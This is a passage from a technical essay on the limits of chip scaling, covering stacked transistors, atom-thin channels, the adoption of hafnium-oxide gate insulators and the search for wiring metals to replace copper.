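| N2 | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 |

The gate pitch shrinks by a factor of only 1.23 in twelve years, less than in one of Dennard's generations. It doesn't change at all between A10, due around 2030, and A5. Most of the gain in density comes from reducing the height of the cells, which requires engineers to rearrange the transistors and finally to stack them. Density rises 3.2-fold by 2038, doubling about every seven years. If it doubled every two years, it would rise 64-fold.

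Growth in transistor density has slowed. TSMC, the largest contract chip manufacturer, began producing its "7 nm" generation in 2018 and its "2 nm" generation in late 2025. By the densities More Than Moore lists, the newer generation fits 2.2 times as many transistors into the same area, again about one doubling in seven years. Moore's law refers to transistors per chip, which companies can still increase faster than this by joining several pieces of silicon, as NVIDIA does.

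Even these dates may be optimistic. Imec's earlier roadmap, described in Bits&Chips' *Imec's new roadmap extends to the angstrom age*, put the A2 generation in 2036, and the new one puts it around 2041. Stacked transistors have also been delayed. They were due in 2028 with A10, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans*, but in September 2026 imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* gave the A7 generation, in the early 2030s, as their most likely starting point.

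### Stacked transistors

CMOS circuits need n-type and p-type transistors, which normally sit side by side with a gap between them. IBM Research's *What is a nanostack?* explains that engineers are running out of ways to narrow that gap. Stacking one type on top of the other removes the gap.

In June 2026 IBM (2026) announced a process that does this, with nearly 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail. That is nearly twice the density of the "2 nm" chip IBM announced in 2021. At the pace of Moore's law, density would have increased five- to sixfold in those five years. Most of the improvement came from stacking. More Than Moore gives the new chip's cell height as 64–72 nm, compared with 120–140 nm for the 2021 chip, while the gate pitch shrank only from 45–48 nm to 42–45 nm.

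IBM makes the lower transistors first, bonds a thin layer of silicon on top and builds the upper transistors in it. Electrons move more easily through silicon cut in one direction across the crystal, while the positive carriers in p-type transistors move more easily through silicon cut in another. With two layers, each type of transistor can have the cut that suits it, which improves the material without changing its elements.

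The process is still a laboratory result. The circuit IBM reports testing is an inverter, the simplest logic circuit, and the performance figures are projections. IBM expects production in five years at the earliest, and its history suggests that wide use would take longer. It announced its "2 nm" process in 2021, and IBM Research's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* puts wide adoption of 2 nm chips near the end of this decade. According to More Than Moore, no production chip has yet matched the best-case density of the 2021 design.

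Other groups are at a similar stage. TrendForce cites a report that TSMC has demonstrated a test circuit of about 1,000 stacked transistors. imec raised the proportion of lower transistors that survive manufacturing from 45% to 85%, which is still far too low for a product. If failures were independent, about one in eleven million circuits that needed 100 of these transistors would work.

imec also doubts that IBM's approach will be the quickest. Bonding requires turning the wafer over twice, which distorts it and makes the layers hard to align. It expects manufacturers to begin with a version that carves both transistors out of a single stack of layers.

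### Channels a few atoms thick

A more radical proposal is to replace the silicon in the channel with compounds such as molybdenum disulfide and tungsten diselenide, which form sheets three atoms thick. The gate controls such a thin channel very well, and the sheet still conducts acceptably, whereas silicon that thin conducts poorly.

In June 2026, imec, with ASML and TSMC, presented transistors of this kind on the 300 mm wafers that factories use (imec, 2026). The channels were as short as 28 nm and the gate pitch was 50 nm. Both n-type and p-type transistors switched off fully at zero gate voltage. Of the devices, 94% worked, meaning that they carried more than 100,000 times as much current when on as when off.

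Earlier devices made on such wafers were much larger, so this is an advance, but the pitch is still slightly wider than the 48 nm pitch of silicon chips already on sale. By the same calculation as before, about one in 500 circuits of 100 transistors would work. Always Be Curious places these channels at the far end of imec's roadmap, around 2040.

Even if they succeed, they would not restore Dennard scaling, because the 60-millivolt limit applies to them as much as to silicon. They would also use up most of the gains available from thinner channels, since there is no thinner layer to move to.

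### Whether stacking escapes the limit

Stacking transistors avoids the atomic limit on density, because the size of an atom restricts how many fit side by side but not how many layers a chip can have. IBM told More Than Moore that its design could be extended to more layers.

Heat is a harder problem. IBM projects that its stacked transistors will run up to 50% faster, or use up to 70% less energy, than its 2021 design. If a designer chooses the full energy saving, the same area holds twice as many transistors, each using 30% as much power, and produces 60% as much heat. If the designer chooses speed, each transistor uses as much power as before and the heat per unit area doubles. Under Dennard's rules, transistors became faster and used less energy at the same time. A third or fourth layer would add more heat without another 70% saving, unless the transistors themselves improved again.

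Simulations reported by TechSpot also project a 12–15% rise in power per unit area between the A10 and A5 generations, enough to make a chip about 9 °C hotter at the same voltage. Stacked designs will probably also need power lines on the back of the wafer, leaving less silicon to spread heat sideways. Imec estimates that this could add about 14 °C. Hotter transistors leak more current, which produces still more heat. IBM is looking for a bonding layer that conducts heat better, and says it needs new design software that can model heat in three dimensions.

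When transistors shrank, one pass through the factory produced twice as many for about the same money, so the cost of each nearly halved. Stacking a second layer of transistors adds many steps. imec notes that the bonded version repeats some critical ones, and a fault in either layer can ruin the chip. Stacking may still lower the cost per transistor, since the layers share a wafer and some wiring, but probably by much less than shrinking did.

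Manufacturers can probably keep adding transistors by stacking layers after the gate pitch stops shrinking, as long as they can remove the heat and afford the extra steps. Neither problem comes from a shortage of elements, although a better heat conductor would help with cooling. The heat problem stems from the voltage limit of the mid-2000s. If the voltage could still fall as it did under Dennard's rules, each added layer would need far less cooling.

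## The search for a new gate insulator

Dennard's scaling rules required a thinner gate insulator in every generation, until silicon dioxide could not be made any thinner. Very few elements could provide a replacement.

### Why silicon dioxide stopped getting thinner

Silicon dioxide forms when a factory heats a silicon wafer in oxygen. *Gate Oxides Beyond SiO2* (2008) attributes silicon's dominance of the chip industry to the electronic quality of the boundary between silicon and its oxide. By 2003 manufacturers had thinned the oxide from about 100 nm to 1.2 nm, or five atoms. *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007), an account by four Intel engineers, reports that manufacturers made it no thinner in the next generation.

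The problem was tunnelling. An electron behaves partly as a wave, and the wave can extend right through a thin barrier, so the electron has a small chance of turning up on the other side. The tunnelling current is roughly proportional to

exp(−2*t*√(2*mφ*)/*ħ*),

where *t* is the thickness of the insulator, *φ* is the height of the energy barrier, *m* is the electron's effective mass inside the insulator and *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. In silicon dioxide the barrier is about 3.1 electronvolts (eV) and the effective mass is about 0.4 times that of a free electron. With those values, removing 0.2 nm of oxide multiplies the current by about ten.

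Bohr and colleagues report that gate leakage first appeared in the chips of 2001 and was about 100 times as strong two years later. *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium-based transistors* (Physics Today, 2008) puts it near 100 amperes per square centimetre for a layer approaching 1 nm thick. At 1 volt, that wastes 100 watts for every square centimetre of gate. The insulator could not be made much thinner anyway. Hall, Buiu and colleagues write in *Review and perspective of high-k dielectrics on silicon* that silicon dioxide needs at least three molecular layers, or about 0.7 nm, to keep its normal properties.

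### A thick layer that acts like a thin one

A gate controls the channel by attracting charge into it, in proportion to its capacitance,

*C* = *κε*₀*A*/*t*,

where *A* is the area, *ε*₀ is a constant of nature and *κ* (kappa) is the dielectric constant, which measures how strongly the insulator responds to an electric field. Silicon dioxide has a *κ* of 3.9. An insulator with a higher *κ* can be thicker and still give the same capacitance. Engineers therefore compare insulators by equivalent oxide thickness, the thickness of silicon dioxide that would have the same effect:

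equivalent thickness = *t* × 3.9/*κ*.

Hafnium oxide has a *κ* of about 20, so a 3 nm layer has the same capacitance as 3 × 3.9/20 = 0.59 nm of silicon dioxide. Electrons must tunnel through the full 3 nm, about five times as far. The energy barrier is only about half as high, but the tunneling exponent depends on the square root of the height, so this reduces it by just 29%. The electrons' lower effective mass reduces it further, but the thicker layer still leaks far less.

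Nearly every practical process also leaves a thin film of silicon oxide beneath the new insulator, which adds to the total equivalent thickness. With 0.5 nm of silicon dioxide underneath, the layer in the example acts like 1.09 nm of silicon dioxide.

### Which oxides can touch silicon

Hubbard and Schlom (1996), in *Thermodynamic stability of binary oxides in contact with silicon*, checked which oxides of a single element could touch silicon at 1,000 K (727 °C) without reacting. Silicon might pull the oxygen out of the oxide and leave bare metal. It might also combine with the metal to form a silicide, which conducts electricity, or with the whole oxide to form a silicate. For each possible reaction, Hubbard and Schlom used tables of measured data to find the change in Gibbs free energy,

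Δ*G* = Δ*H* − *T*Δ*S*,

where Δ*H* is the heat absorbed, *T* is the temperature and Δ*S* is the change in entropy. A reaction can proceed by itself only if Δ*G* is negative, so one reaction with a negative value was enough to eliminate an oxide.

Most of the periodic table failed. Besides silicon itself, the elements whose oxides survived were:

- lithium
- beryllium, magnesium, calcium and strontium
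- scandium, yttrium and the rare earths
- zirconium and hafnium
- thorium and uranium
- aluminium

The list contains twelve elements plus the rare earths, a family of about fifteen. It was generous, because an oxide stayed on it unless the data ruled it out. The data proved stability only for the oxides of beryllium, magnesium, zirconium and, in one version of the abstract, calcium. They did not prove it for the oxide of hafnium, the element the industry eventually chose.

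A gate insulator must also store charge well, remain stable in air and have a wide band gap, which is the energy needed to free an electron to carry current. Hall and colleagues require a gap above 5 eV, which usually gives a high enough barrier against leakage.

| Reason for rejection | Elements whose oxides drop out |
|---|---|
| Radioactive | Thorium, uranium |
| Reacts readily with water | Lithium, calcium, strontium |
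| *κ* of about 10 or less | Beryllium, magnesium, aluminium |
| Band gap too narrow | Some rare earths, such as cerium |

Hafnium, zirconium, scandium, yttrium, lanthanum and several other rare earths remain. The cut-offs depend partly on judgement. Lanthanum remains even though its oxide also absorbs moisture, and Hall and colleagues still thought cerium worth investigating for later generations.

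The next table compares some of these oxides with two that failed the silicon test. The values are typical and vary with how the material is made.

| Oxide | *κ* | Band gap (eV) | Thickness equivalent to 1 nm of silicon dioxide | Stable on silicon at 1,000 K? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon dioxide | 3.9 | 9 | 1.0 nm | Yes |
| Aluminium oxide | 10 | 8.8 | 2.6 nm | Not ruled out |
| Yttrium oxide | 15 | 5.6 | 3.8 nm | Not ruled out |
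| Hafnium oxide | 20–25 | 5.5–6 | 5.1–6.4 nm | Not ruled out |
| Zirconium oxide | 25 | 5.8 | 6.4 nm | Yes |
| Lanthanum oxide | 30 | 6 | 7.7 nm | Not ruled out |
| Tantalum oxide | 22 | 4.4 | 5.6 nm | No |
| Titanium dioxide | 80 | 3.5 | 20.5 nm | No |

Materials with a high *κ* tend to have a narrow band gap. Titanium dioxide has by far the highest *κ* in the table, but it would make a leaky barrier even if it didn't react with silicon.

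Combining the surviving oxides made the list longer again. Hubbard, Tan and colleagues (1999), in *Alternate Gate Oxides for Silicon Mosfets Using High-k Dielectrics*, estimated *κ* for every known inorganic compound composed of silicon-compatible oxides. They used the Clausius–Mossotti equation,

*κ* = (1 + 2*x*)/(1 − *x*), with *x* = 4π*α*/3*V*,

where *α* measures how easily an electric field shifts the charges in the material and *V* is the volume they occupy. The result is very sensitive to *x*. Raising *x* by 6%, from 0.85 to 0.90, lifts *κ* from 18 to 28. That makes combinations worth trying, but it also makes the estimates uncertain. Schlom (2002), in *Epitaxial Oxides on Silicon for Alternative Gate Dielectrics and More*, reported 13 silicon-compatible materials with a *κ* above 20, at least six of which had band gaps of 5 eV or more.

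Rearranging the same atoms also changes *κ*. Calculations cited by Hall and colleagues give a *κ* of 26 for hafnium oxide in its cubic crystal form and 20 to 33 in its tetragonal form, depending on direction. The ordinary monoclinic form has a much lower *κ*.

### Why hafnium beat zirconium

Hafnium and zirconium are chemically very similar, and early work considered both. In *Advanced high-κ dielectric stacks with polySi and metal gates*, a review of research at IBM, Gusev, Narayanan and Frank explain that factories heated transistors to 1,000 °C or more after building the gate, which was then made of silicon. At those temperatures, zirconium oxide formed a silicide where it touched the gate, but hafnium oxide didn't.

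The thermodynamic case for this choice is less clear. In *Phase stability of hafnium oxide and zirconium oxide on silicon substrate*, Shin and Liu (2007) calculated that hafnium oxide is stable on silicon from 670 to 1,700 K and zirconium oxide from 879 to 1,630 K. Both ranges include 1,000 °C (1,273 K). The ranges differ largely because forming the two silicates releases different amounts of energy, but that difference is only 0.6 kilojoules per mole of atoms, less than the calculation's uncertainty of about 1 kilojoule. Shin and Liu suggest that scarce oxygen explains the failures, because zirconium oxide is then stable only in a very narrow range of conditions. Fast manufacturing steps may also end before the materials reach equilibrium.

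*Thermodynamic considerations in the stability of binary oxides for alternative gate dielectrics* (2004) notes that several oxides predicted to be stable still formed unwanted layers during high-temperature processing, so passing a thermodynamic test didn't guarantee that an oxide would work in manufacturing.

Hafnium oxide crystallises at 300–500 °C, depending on its thickness, and researchers worried that uneven crystals would make transistors differ from one another. IBM's researchers added silicon and nitrogen to keep the layer from crystallising. Silicon also helped electrons flow through the channel below, but it lowered *κ* from 20–25 to 10–15.

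### From a material to a product

Intel started its research around 1996 and tried oxides of aluminium, titanium, tantalum, hafnium, zirconium and lanthanum, along with two silicates. For the first two years every candidate worked poorly, because charge trapped in the layer kept changing the voltage needed to switch the device.

The engineers traced this to their deposition method, which left tiny gaps and pockets in the layer. They changed to atomic layer deposition, in which a gas reacts with the surface of the wafer until a single layer of atoms covers it, and then the reaction stops. The machine pumps out the gas and lets in a second one, which reacts with the first layer to add another. Repeating the cycle builds a smooth film of exactly the desired thickness. Both hafnium and zirconium oxides then behaved much more steadily.

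The first transistors with the new insulators needed too much voltage to turn on, and current moved through them slowly. The bonds that give hafnium oxide its high *κ* also vibrate, and the vibrations disturb electrons in the channel. A metal gate holds hundreds of times more electrons than a silicon one, and these electrons screen out the vibrations. It also avoids the layer depleted of charge that forms at the bottom of a silicon gate. Gusev and colleagues estimate that this layer acted like an extra 0.3–0.4 nm of insulator, which is more than half the effective thickness of the 3 nm of hafnium oxide in the earlier example.

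Intel needed one metal for n-type transistors and another for p-type, but few suitable metals could withstand the later heating steps. Intel therefore added the metals after the hottest steps, which many competitors thought too difficult. Intel made working transistors in mid-2003 and a memory chip with more than a billion of them in January 2006. The first 16 production processors followed in November 2007, according to Intel's *Sixteen Eco-Friendly, Faster and 'Cooler' Chips* (2007).

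Some of the groundwork came from outside Intel. Physics Today describes a research centre, financed by two industry consortia, where researchers from 14 universities evaluated hundreds of combinations of insulators and gate materials. Carlton Osburn, who directed the centre, says it played a pivotal role in identifying the hafnium family. Bohr told Physics Today that the new process added only about 3% to the cost of a wafer.

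Intel (2007) reported that replacing silicon dioxide with hafnium oxide cut gate leakage by more than a factor of ten. Gusev and colleagues at IBM measured a reduction of more than a thousandfold in laboratory transistors, but they compared insulators with the same equivalent thickness, 1.6 nm, while Intel compared a new product generation with transistors that used silicon dioxide. Intel's new transistors also carried over 20% more current when on, or leaked less than a fifth as much between source and drain when off. Hafnium oxide couldn't remove the limit on lowering the voltage, because that limit comes from heat-driven electrons in the channel.

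### How computers helped

Computing contributed most clearly to the metal gate. Intel and others used theory and simulations to show that more electrons in the gate would screen out the vibrations, and experiments then confirmed it. This helped engineers solve a problem that was holding up the project, though nobody has measured how much time it saved.

Simulation played a smaller part in choosing hafnium. Hubbard and Schlom relied on laboratory measurements and fairly simple arithmetic. *First-principles theoretical evaluation of crystalline zirconia and hafnia as gate oxides* used quantum-mechanical calculations to predict that both materials had considerable potential. But it describes them as the two important candidates of the time, so researchers had already singled them out. Shin and Liu published their comparison the year Intel began production.

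*Deep-Learning-Accelerated Dopant Selection for High-k HfO2 Dielectrics* (2026) uses machine learning to compare yttrium, silicon and aluminium as additives in two crystal forms of hafnium oxide. In the orthorhombic form, silicon gives the strongest dielectric response but the least stable material, while yttrium gives the widest band gap and much better stability. Dielectric response and stability are almost unrelated across the six combinations, which suggests that engineers could improve both, although the sample is small. One of the dielectric values is only about 4, far below hafnium oxide's usual 20–25, so the study probably describes the response to light rather than the *κ* that matters in a gate. The predictions still need to be tested in real transistors.

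### Hafnium oxide's successors

Leading chips have used hafnium-based insulators from the "45 nm" generation of 2007 to today's "2 nm". Over that period engineers changed the shape of the transistor instead of finding another element. The industry's roadmap had called for an equivalent thickness of 0.35 nm by the "22 nm" generation, but wrapping the gate around a fin, and later around thin sheets, improved the gate's control of the channel without such a low equivalent thickness.

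A higher *κ* would also help less than it used to. In the earlier stack, with 3 nm of hafnium oxide on 0.5 nm of silicon dioxide, doubling *κ* from 20 to 40 cuts the equivalent thickness by 27%, from 1.09 to 0.79 nm. Doubling it again to 80 saves only another 18%. The total can't fall below 0.5 nm while the silicon dioxide stays, however high the upper layer's *κ*. Osburn (2006) therefore proposed almost eliminating the lower layer in designs below about 0.7 nm. *High-K materials and metal gates for CMOS applications* describes thinning it by oxygen scavenging, which draws oxygen out of the stack.

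Engineers originally passed over zirconium, but mixing it with hafnium offers another route. Some of these mixtures are ferroelectric, meaning that their positive and negative charges stay displaced after the voltage is removed, so memory devices can use them to retain information without power. In logic transistors, engineers want the strong response to voltage that occurs near the change from one crystal arrangement to another. In 2022 a group led from the University of California, Berkeley, made a stack of alternating hafnium and zirconium oxides about 2 nm thick, with an equivalent thickness of about 0.65 nm. The group reached this figure without scavenging oxygen from the lower layer.

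Atom-thin channels have few loose bonds on their surfaces for the gases in atomic layer deposition to attach to, so an insulator tends to grow in patches. In 2025 researchers at Peking University built transistors with a channel of bismuth oxyselenide, a compound of bismuth, oxygen and selenium. The insulator forms when the channel material oxidises, much as silicon dioxide forms on silicon. Bismuth oxide isn't among the materials that passed Hubbard and Schlom's test, but that test applies only to insulators touching silicon.

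The new insulator needed little raw material. A 3 nm film of hafnium oxide covering a 300 mm wafer weighs about 2 milligrams, so the films on a million wafers contain about 2 kilograms, although factories use more because much of the gas goes to waste. But only a handful of elements were good choices for an insulator that had to touch silicon and survive the heat of the factory, and nobody has found a clearly better one since 2007. Engineers kept improving transistors by combining those few elements, changing the shape of the gate or, as with bismuth, replacing the silicon that had ruled out most other elements.

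## The search for better wiring metals

Shrinking improved transistors for decades, but it has always made the wires between them worse. A chip the size of a postage stamp can contain 100 kilometres of copper wire, according to *Nanoscale wires could make computer chips more efficient* (Gibson, 2026), and the narrowest wires are now about 11 nm wide. Engineers looking for a better metal have been able to compare every serious candidate because the periodic table contains fewer than a hundred metals.

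### Why thin wires conduct badly

The resistance of a wire is

*R* = *ρL*/*A*,

where *L* is its length, *A* is the area of its cross-section and *ρ* is the resistivity, a property of the material. If an engineer divides every dimension by κ, as in Dennard's rules, the length falls by κ and the area by κ², so the resistance rises by κ. The wire's capacitance falls by κ. Its delay depends on resistance times capacitance and so stays the same, while the transistors get faster.

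That assumes a constant resistivity, but in very thin wires the resistivity rises too. The mean free path is the average distance an electron travels in a metal before a vibration of the crystal deflects it. *Epitaxial metals for interconnects beyond Cu* (2020) gives 39 nm for copper at room temperature. In a thinner wire, the electron usually hits a surface first. A smooth surface reflects it and preserves its forward motion, but a rough one scatters it in a random direction.

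For a film of thickness *d*, the standard approximation is

*ρ* ≈ *ρ*₀[1 + (3/8)(1 − *p*)*λ*/*d*],

where *ρ*₀ is the resistivity of a thick piece of the metal, *λ* is the mean free path and *p* is the fraction of electrons that the surfaces reflect like a mirror. For copper 10 nm thick with fully rough surfaces (*p* = 0), the bracket comes to 1 + 0.375 × 3.9, or about 2.5. The resistivity rises from 1.7 to about 4.1 microohm-centimetres (µΩ·cm).

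The approximation holds only when the film is thicker than the mean free path, but the full formula gives 2.7 for this film, so the error is modest. The formula has more important omissions, including the fact that a wire has four surfaces where a film has two. Nobody has a complete theory for four surfaces, according to *Selecting alternative metals for advanced interconnects*, a survey from imec by Soulié, Sankaran and colleagues (2024).

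The formula also ignores grain boundaries. Metal films consist of many small crystals, or grains, and electrons scatter where two grains meet. Measurements cited by Soulié and colleagues indicate that this scattering can matter more than scattering at the surfaces. *Epitaxial metals for interconnects beyond Cu* argues for wires made from a single crystal, which would have no grain boundaries, but factories have no established way to make them.

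### The space copper gives up

Copper atoms drift into the surrounding insulation and can eventually short-circuit neighbouring wires. Manufacturers therefore coat each wire's trench with tantalum nitride, which blocks the copper, and then with cobalt or ruthenium, which helps the copper stick. The two layers together, here called the liner, carry very little of the current. Soulié and colleagues report that the liner stops working properly when it is thinner than 2–3 nm.

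In a trench 12 nm wide and 24 nm deep, a 2 nm liner on the sides and floor leaves a copper core of 8 by 22 nm, about 61% of the cross-section. A 3 nm liner would leave 44%. The next table shows the effect of a 2 nm liner in trenches of several sizes. The last column also includes surface scattering, calculated from the approximation above with *p* = 0 and *d* as the width of the copper core.

| Trench, width × depth | Copper's share of the area | Resistance per unit length from trench size alone | With liner and scattering |
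|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 80 nm | 88% | 1 | 1 |
| 20 × 40 nm | 76% | 4 | 6 |
| 12 × 24 nm | 61% | 11 | 32 |
| 8 × 16 nm | 44% | 25 | about 170 |
| 6 × 12 nm | 28% | 44 | about 830 |

Today's leading chips are near the third row. The last row corresponds to the 12 nm pitch that the 2024 roadmap in Soulié and colleagues' survey expected wires to reach by 2035. The figures are rough because the calculation leaves out grain boundaries, but copper clearly becomes a poor choice well before wires reach that size.

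### From aluminium to copper

The industry has replaced its main wiring metal once before. Early chips used aluminium, and in 1997 IBM announced that it would make chips with copper wiring. Copper's bulk resistivity is about 37% lower than aluminium's.

Soulié and colleagues say the main reason for the change from aluminium to copper was instead that aluminium wires wore out. Moving electrons push metal atoms along the wire, a process called electromigration. The atoms leave gaps at one end, which can break the circuit, and pile up at the other, where they can touch a neighbouring wire. Copper atoms are bound more tightly, so copper can carry more current before this happens.

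Copper was hard to etch, however, so factories had to cut trenches in the insulation, coat them, fill them with copper and polish away the excess. Changing one element required a new manufacturing process, as the change to hafnium oxide did ten years later.

### A ranking of every metal

When a wire is much thinner than the mean free path, the 1 in the bracket hardly matters, and the approximation reduces to

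*ρ* ≈ (3/8)(1 − *p*)*ρ*₀*λ*/*d*.

The metal now enters only through the product *ρ*₀*λ*, so the best metal for a very thin wire is the one with the lowest product. In the simplest model of a metal,

*ρ*₀*λ* = *mv*/*ne*²,

where *n* is the number of conducting electrons per unit volume, *v* is their speed, *m* is their mass and *e* is their charge. Heating the metal raises *ρ*₀ and shortens *λ* by the same factor, so the product stays the same. For copper this model gives 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ Ω·m², close to the accepted 6.8.

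Real metals depart from the simple model. In 2016 Daniel Gall of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute used quantum mechanics to calculate the product of resistivity and electron mean free path for the twenty most conductive elements. Even in copper, the electrons' average speed differed from the simple prediction by 29%. Gall found that in the limit of very narrow wires, rhodium would conduct 2.1 times as well as copper and iridium 1.8 times as well. Molybdenum, cobalt and ruthenium would conduct about as well as copper.

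From this ranking, Soulié and colleagues kept the six elements with a product below copper's, a bulk resistivity under 10 µΩ·cm and a higher melting point than copper. A higher melting point usually means that the atoms are harder to dislodge. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures, the final one with the film formula at *p* = 0.

| Metal | *ρ*₀ (µΩ·cm) | *λ* (nm) | *ρ*₀*λ* (10⁻¹⁶ Ω·m²) | Conductivity in the narrow limit (copper = 1) | Film thickness at which it matches copper |
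|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodium | 4.7 | 6.8 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 4.5 nm |
| Iridium | 5.0 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 3.4 nm |
| Ruthenium | 5.7 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 nm |
| Nickel | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 1.9 nm |
| Cobalt | 5.1 | 9.4 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 nm |
| Molybdenum | 5.3 | 10.9 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 nm |
| Copper | 1.7 | 40.7 | 6.8 | 1 | – |

Ruthenium and cobalt conduct better in some crystal directions than others. The table gives values for their best direction, which is partly why they do better here than in Gall's summary.

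All six have much higher bulk resistivities than copper, so they outperform it only in very thin films. The measured crossover comes earlier, somewhere below 5–10 nm depending on the metal, probably because grain boundaries raise copper's resistivity more. The ranking is also approximate. Gall's group later measured thin tungsten films and found that one crystal orientation conducted nearly twice as well as another. Zheng, a member of the group, told AIP Publishing that the advantages of rhodium, iridium and nickel "may be smaller than predicted".

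Soulié and colleagues call the screening of pure metals "exhaustive". This is the clearest case so far of the argument from finite elements, since engineers have a complete list that nobody can add to. Even a perfect choice from that list would achieve little. In very thin wires, resistivity rises in proportion to 1/*d* and the cross-section shrinks with *d*², so the resistance per unit length rises with 1/*d*³. A metal that conducts 2.1 times as well therefore allows wires to be only 22% narrower for the same resistance, whereas one of Dennard's generations made everything 29% narrower.

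Computers helped a good deal in this search. The mean free path is hard to measure directly, and calculating it for each metal takes a lot of computing. The product of the mean free path and the resistivity takes fairly little computing, because it depends only on the energies and velocities of the conducting electrons. Computers couldn't predict the grain size in a real film, though, so imec still had to make and measure films of the promising metals.

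### Cobalt, ruthenium and molybdenum

Cobalt reached commercial chips first. Intel used it for the narrowest wires of its "10 nm" generation, then returned to copper, with a cobalt coating, in its Intel 4 generation. Cobalt resists electromigration better than copper, but like copper it drifts into the insulation, so it needs a barrier.

Ruthenium needs only 0.3 nm of titanium nitride to make it stick. In a trench 8 nm wide and 24 nm deep, copper with a 2 nm liner would fill 46% of the area, while ruthenium would fill 91%. Soulié and colleagues project that the ruthenium wire would have about a third of the copper wire's resistance. They attribute the advantage to the extra space for metal and say that ruthenium's resistivity is no lower than copper's at these sizes. Ruthenium's low *ρ*₀*λ*, which made it a candidate, only keeps its resistivity from being higher than copper's.

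Factories can also etch ruthenium, which lets them make taller wires. At a width of 8 nm, raising the height from two or three times the width to five times would cut the resistance to about a fifth of a conventional copper wire's. Test wires have reached heights of six times their width. But taller wires have more capacitance between neighbours, so imec's leading design puts air gaps between them to reduce it.

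Electromigration is hardly a problem in ruthenium wires. In one experiment, gaps formed only at 150–200 million amperes per square centimetre, when the current had heated the wires by about 260 °C.

Molybdenum conducts slightly worse than ruthenium in thin films, but it sticks to insulators without an extra layer and costs far less. However, air can oxidize about 1 nm of its surface, a serious loss from a 10 nm wire. Rhodium and iridium, the top two metals in the ranking, are expensive and bond poorly to insulators. Soulié and colleagues judged that most of the steps needed to manufacture with them were still at the research stage.

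### What manufacturers use in 2026

Most processor wiring is still copper, with cobalt in some of the shortest connections and in liners. In 2024 Soulié and colleagues rated most manufacturing steps for ruthenium and molybdenum as usable but risky. Work to make these steps routine continues, and Lam Research's *Lam and imec Expand Collaboration to Advance Manufacturability of Next-Gen 3D Integration* lists molybdenum wiring and ruthenium etching among its topics.

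Manufacturers have adopted molybdenum fastest in flash memory, the storage in phones and solid-state drives. Flash chips stack memory cells in hundreds of layers, and each layer has its own control wires, which manufacturers used to make from tungsten. Above about 300 layers, the wires' resistance is too high, and the fluorine used to deposit the tungsten causes leakage. Long Yue (2026), in *SemiAnalysis: Flash Manufacturing Is Moving from Tungsten to Molybdenum*, reports that Samsung began mass production with molybdenum in 2024 and Micron in 2025. SK Hynix plans a 375-layer chip by the end of 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that molybdenum's share of flash capacity will grow from around 5% in 2025 to about 30% in 2027.

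Tungsten and molybdenum conduct almost equally well in bulk, with resistivities of about 5.3 µΩ·cm. Semiconductor Industry Observation's *Tungsten Out, Molybdenum In* (2026) explains that molybdenum's resistivity rises only about 60% as much as tungsten's in very small structures. Molybdenum also needs no barrier layer, while the barriers around tungsten take up 30–40% of the usable thickness in the tallest stacks.

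The same article puts Samsung's molybdenum purchases at about 4 tonnes in 2025 and 10 tonnes in 2026, with a forecast of 80 tonnes in 2030. Few elements make good wiring, but molybdenum is in no danger of running out, since mines produce roughly 250,000 tonnes a year and even the 2030 figure is about 0.03% of that.

### Compounds of two or more metals

Compounds add many more candidates to the pure elements. Random mixtures of metals conduct badly because the disorder scatters electrons, but compounds with a regular arrangement of atoms can conduct nearly as well as pure metals. *Exploring binary intermetallics for advanced interconnect applications using ab initio simulations* (2025) describes a trade-off that also affects the pure elements. A short mean free path makes a metal's resistivity less sensitive to the size of the wire, but the frequent scattering that shortens the path also raises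 the bulk resistivity. The study therefore concentrated on compounds based on metals that already conduct well.

Calculations have found many compounds of two metals with a lower *ρ*₀*λ* than copper, though Soulié and colleagues say that only a few beat ruthenium. These compounds are harder to manufacture than to identify. Nickel aluminide, the most studied, needs almost exactly equal numbers of nickel and aluminium atoms, and factories would have to control the proportion to better than 1% across the whole wafer. Its best ordinary films also needed heating to 420–600 °C, while a chip's wiring can withstand only about 400 °C during manufacture. In air, the aluminium oxidises more readily than the nickel, which changes the composition just below the surface.

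### Niobium phosphide

In all these metals, the surface makes conduction worse. Some compounds, known as topological semimetals, have electron states at their surfaces that conduct better than the interior. If the surfaces contribute a fixed conductance *G* and the interior has conductivity *σ*, a film of thickness *d* has an effective resistivity of

*ρ* = *d*/(*G* + *σd*),

which falls as the film gets thinner.

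Khan, Ramdas and colleagues found that the resistivity of niobium phosphide falls as its films get thinner (*Surface conduction and reduced electrical resistivity in ultrathin noncrystalline NbP semimetal*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). The group, based mainly at Stanford University, deposited the films at 400 °C. At room temperature, resistivity fell from about 200 µΩ·cm in a stack with 80 nm of the compound to 34 µΩ·cm in a layer 1.5 nm thick. Ordinary metals of that thickness are typically near 100 µΩ·cm.

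As a topological semimetal film gets thinner, its resistance rises even if its resistivity falls. A strip of fixed length and width has a resistance proportional to 1/(*G* + *σd*), where *G* is the conductance of its surfaces, *σ* is the conductivity of its interior and *d* is its thickness. This resistance rises as *d* shrinks, though much more slowly than in copper. In Khan and colleagues' comparison, thinning films from about 20 to 5 nm raised the resistance of ordinary metals 10- to 100-fold, but less than doubled that of topological semimetals.

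The films were mostly amorphous, with only small patches of crystal. That is encouraging because Soulié and colleagues had expected topological semimetals to require single-crystal wires. Mariani, Balduini and colleagues (2025) reported in *Orientation dependent resistivity scaling in mesoscopic NbP crystals* that the effect also depends on direction in crystals of niobium phosphide. Khan and colleagues aren't certain why the amorphous films conduct so well. The cause may be topological surface states that survive disorder, or a layer of free electrons where the compound meets the niobium beneath it, in which case the film would depend on that niobium.

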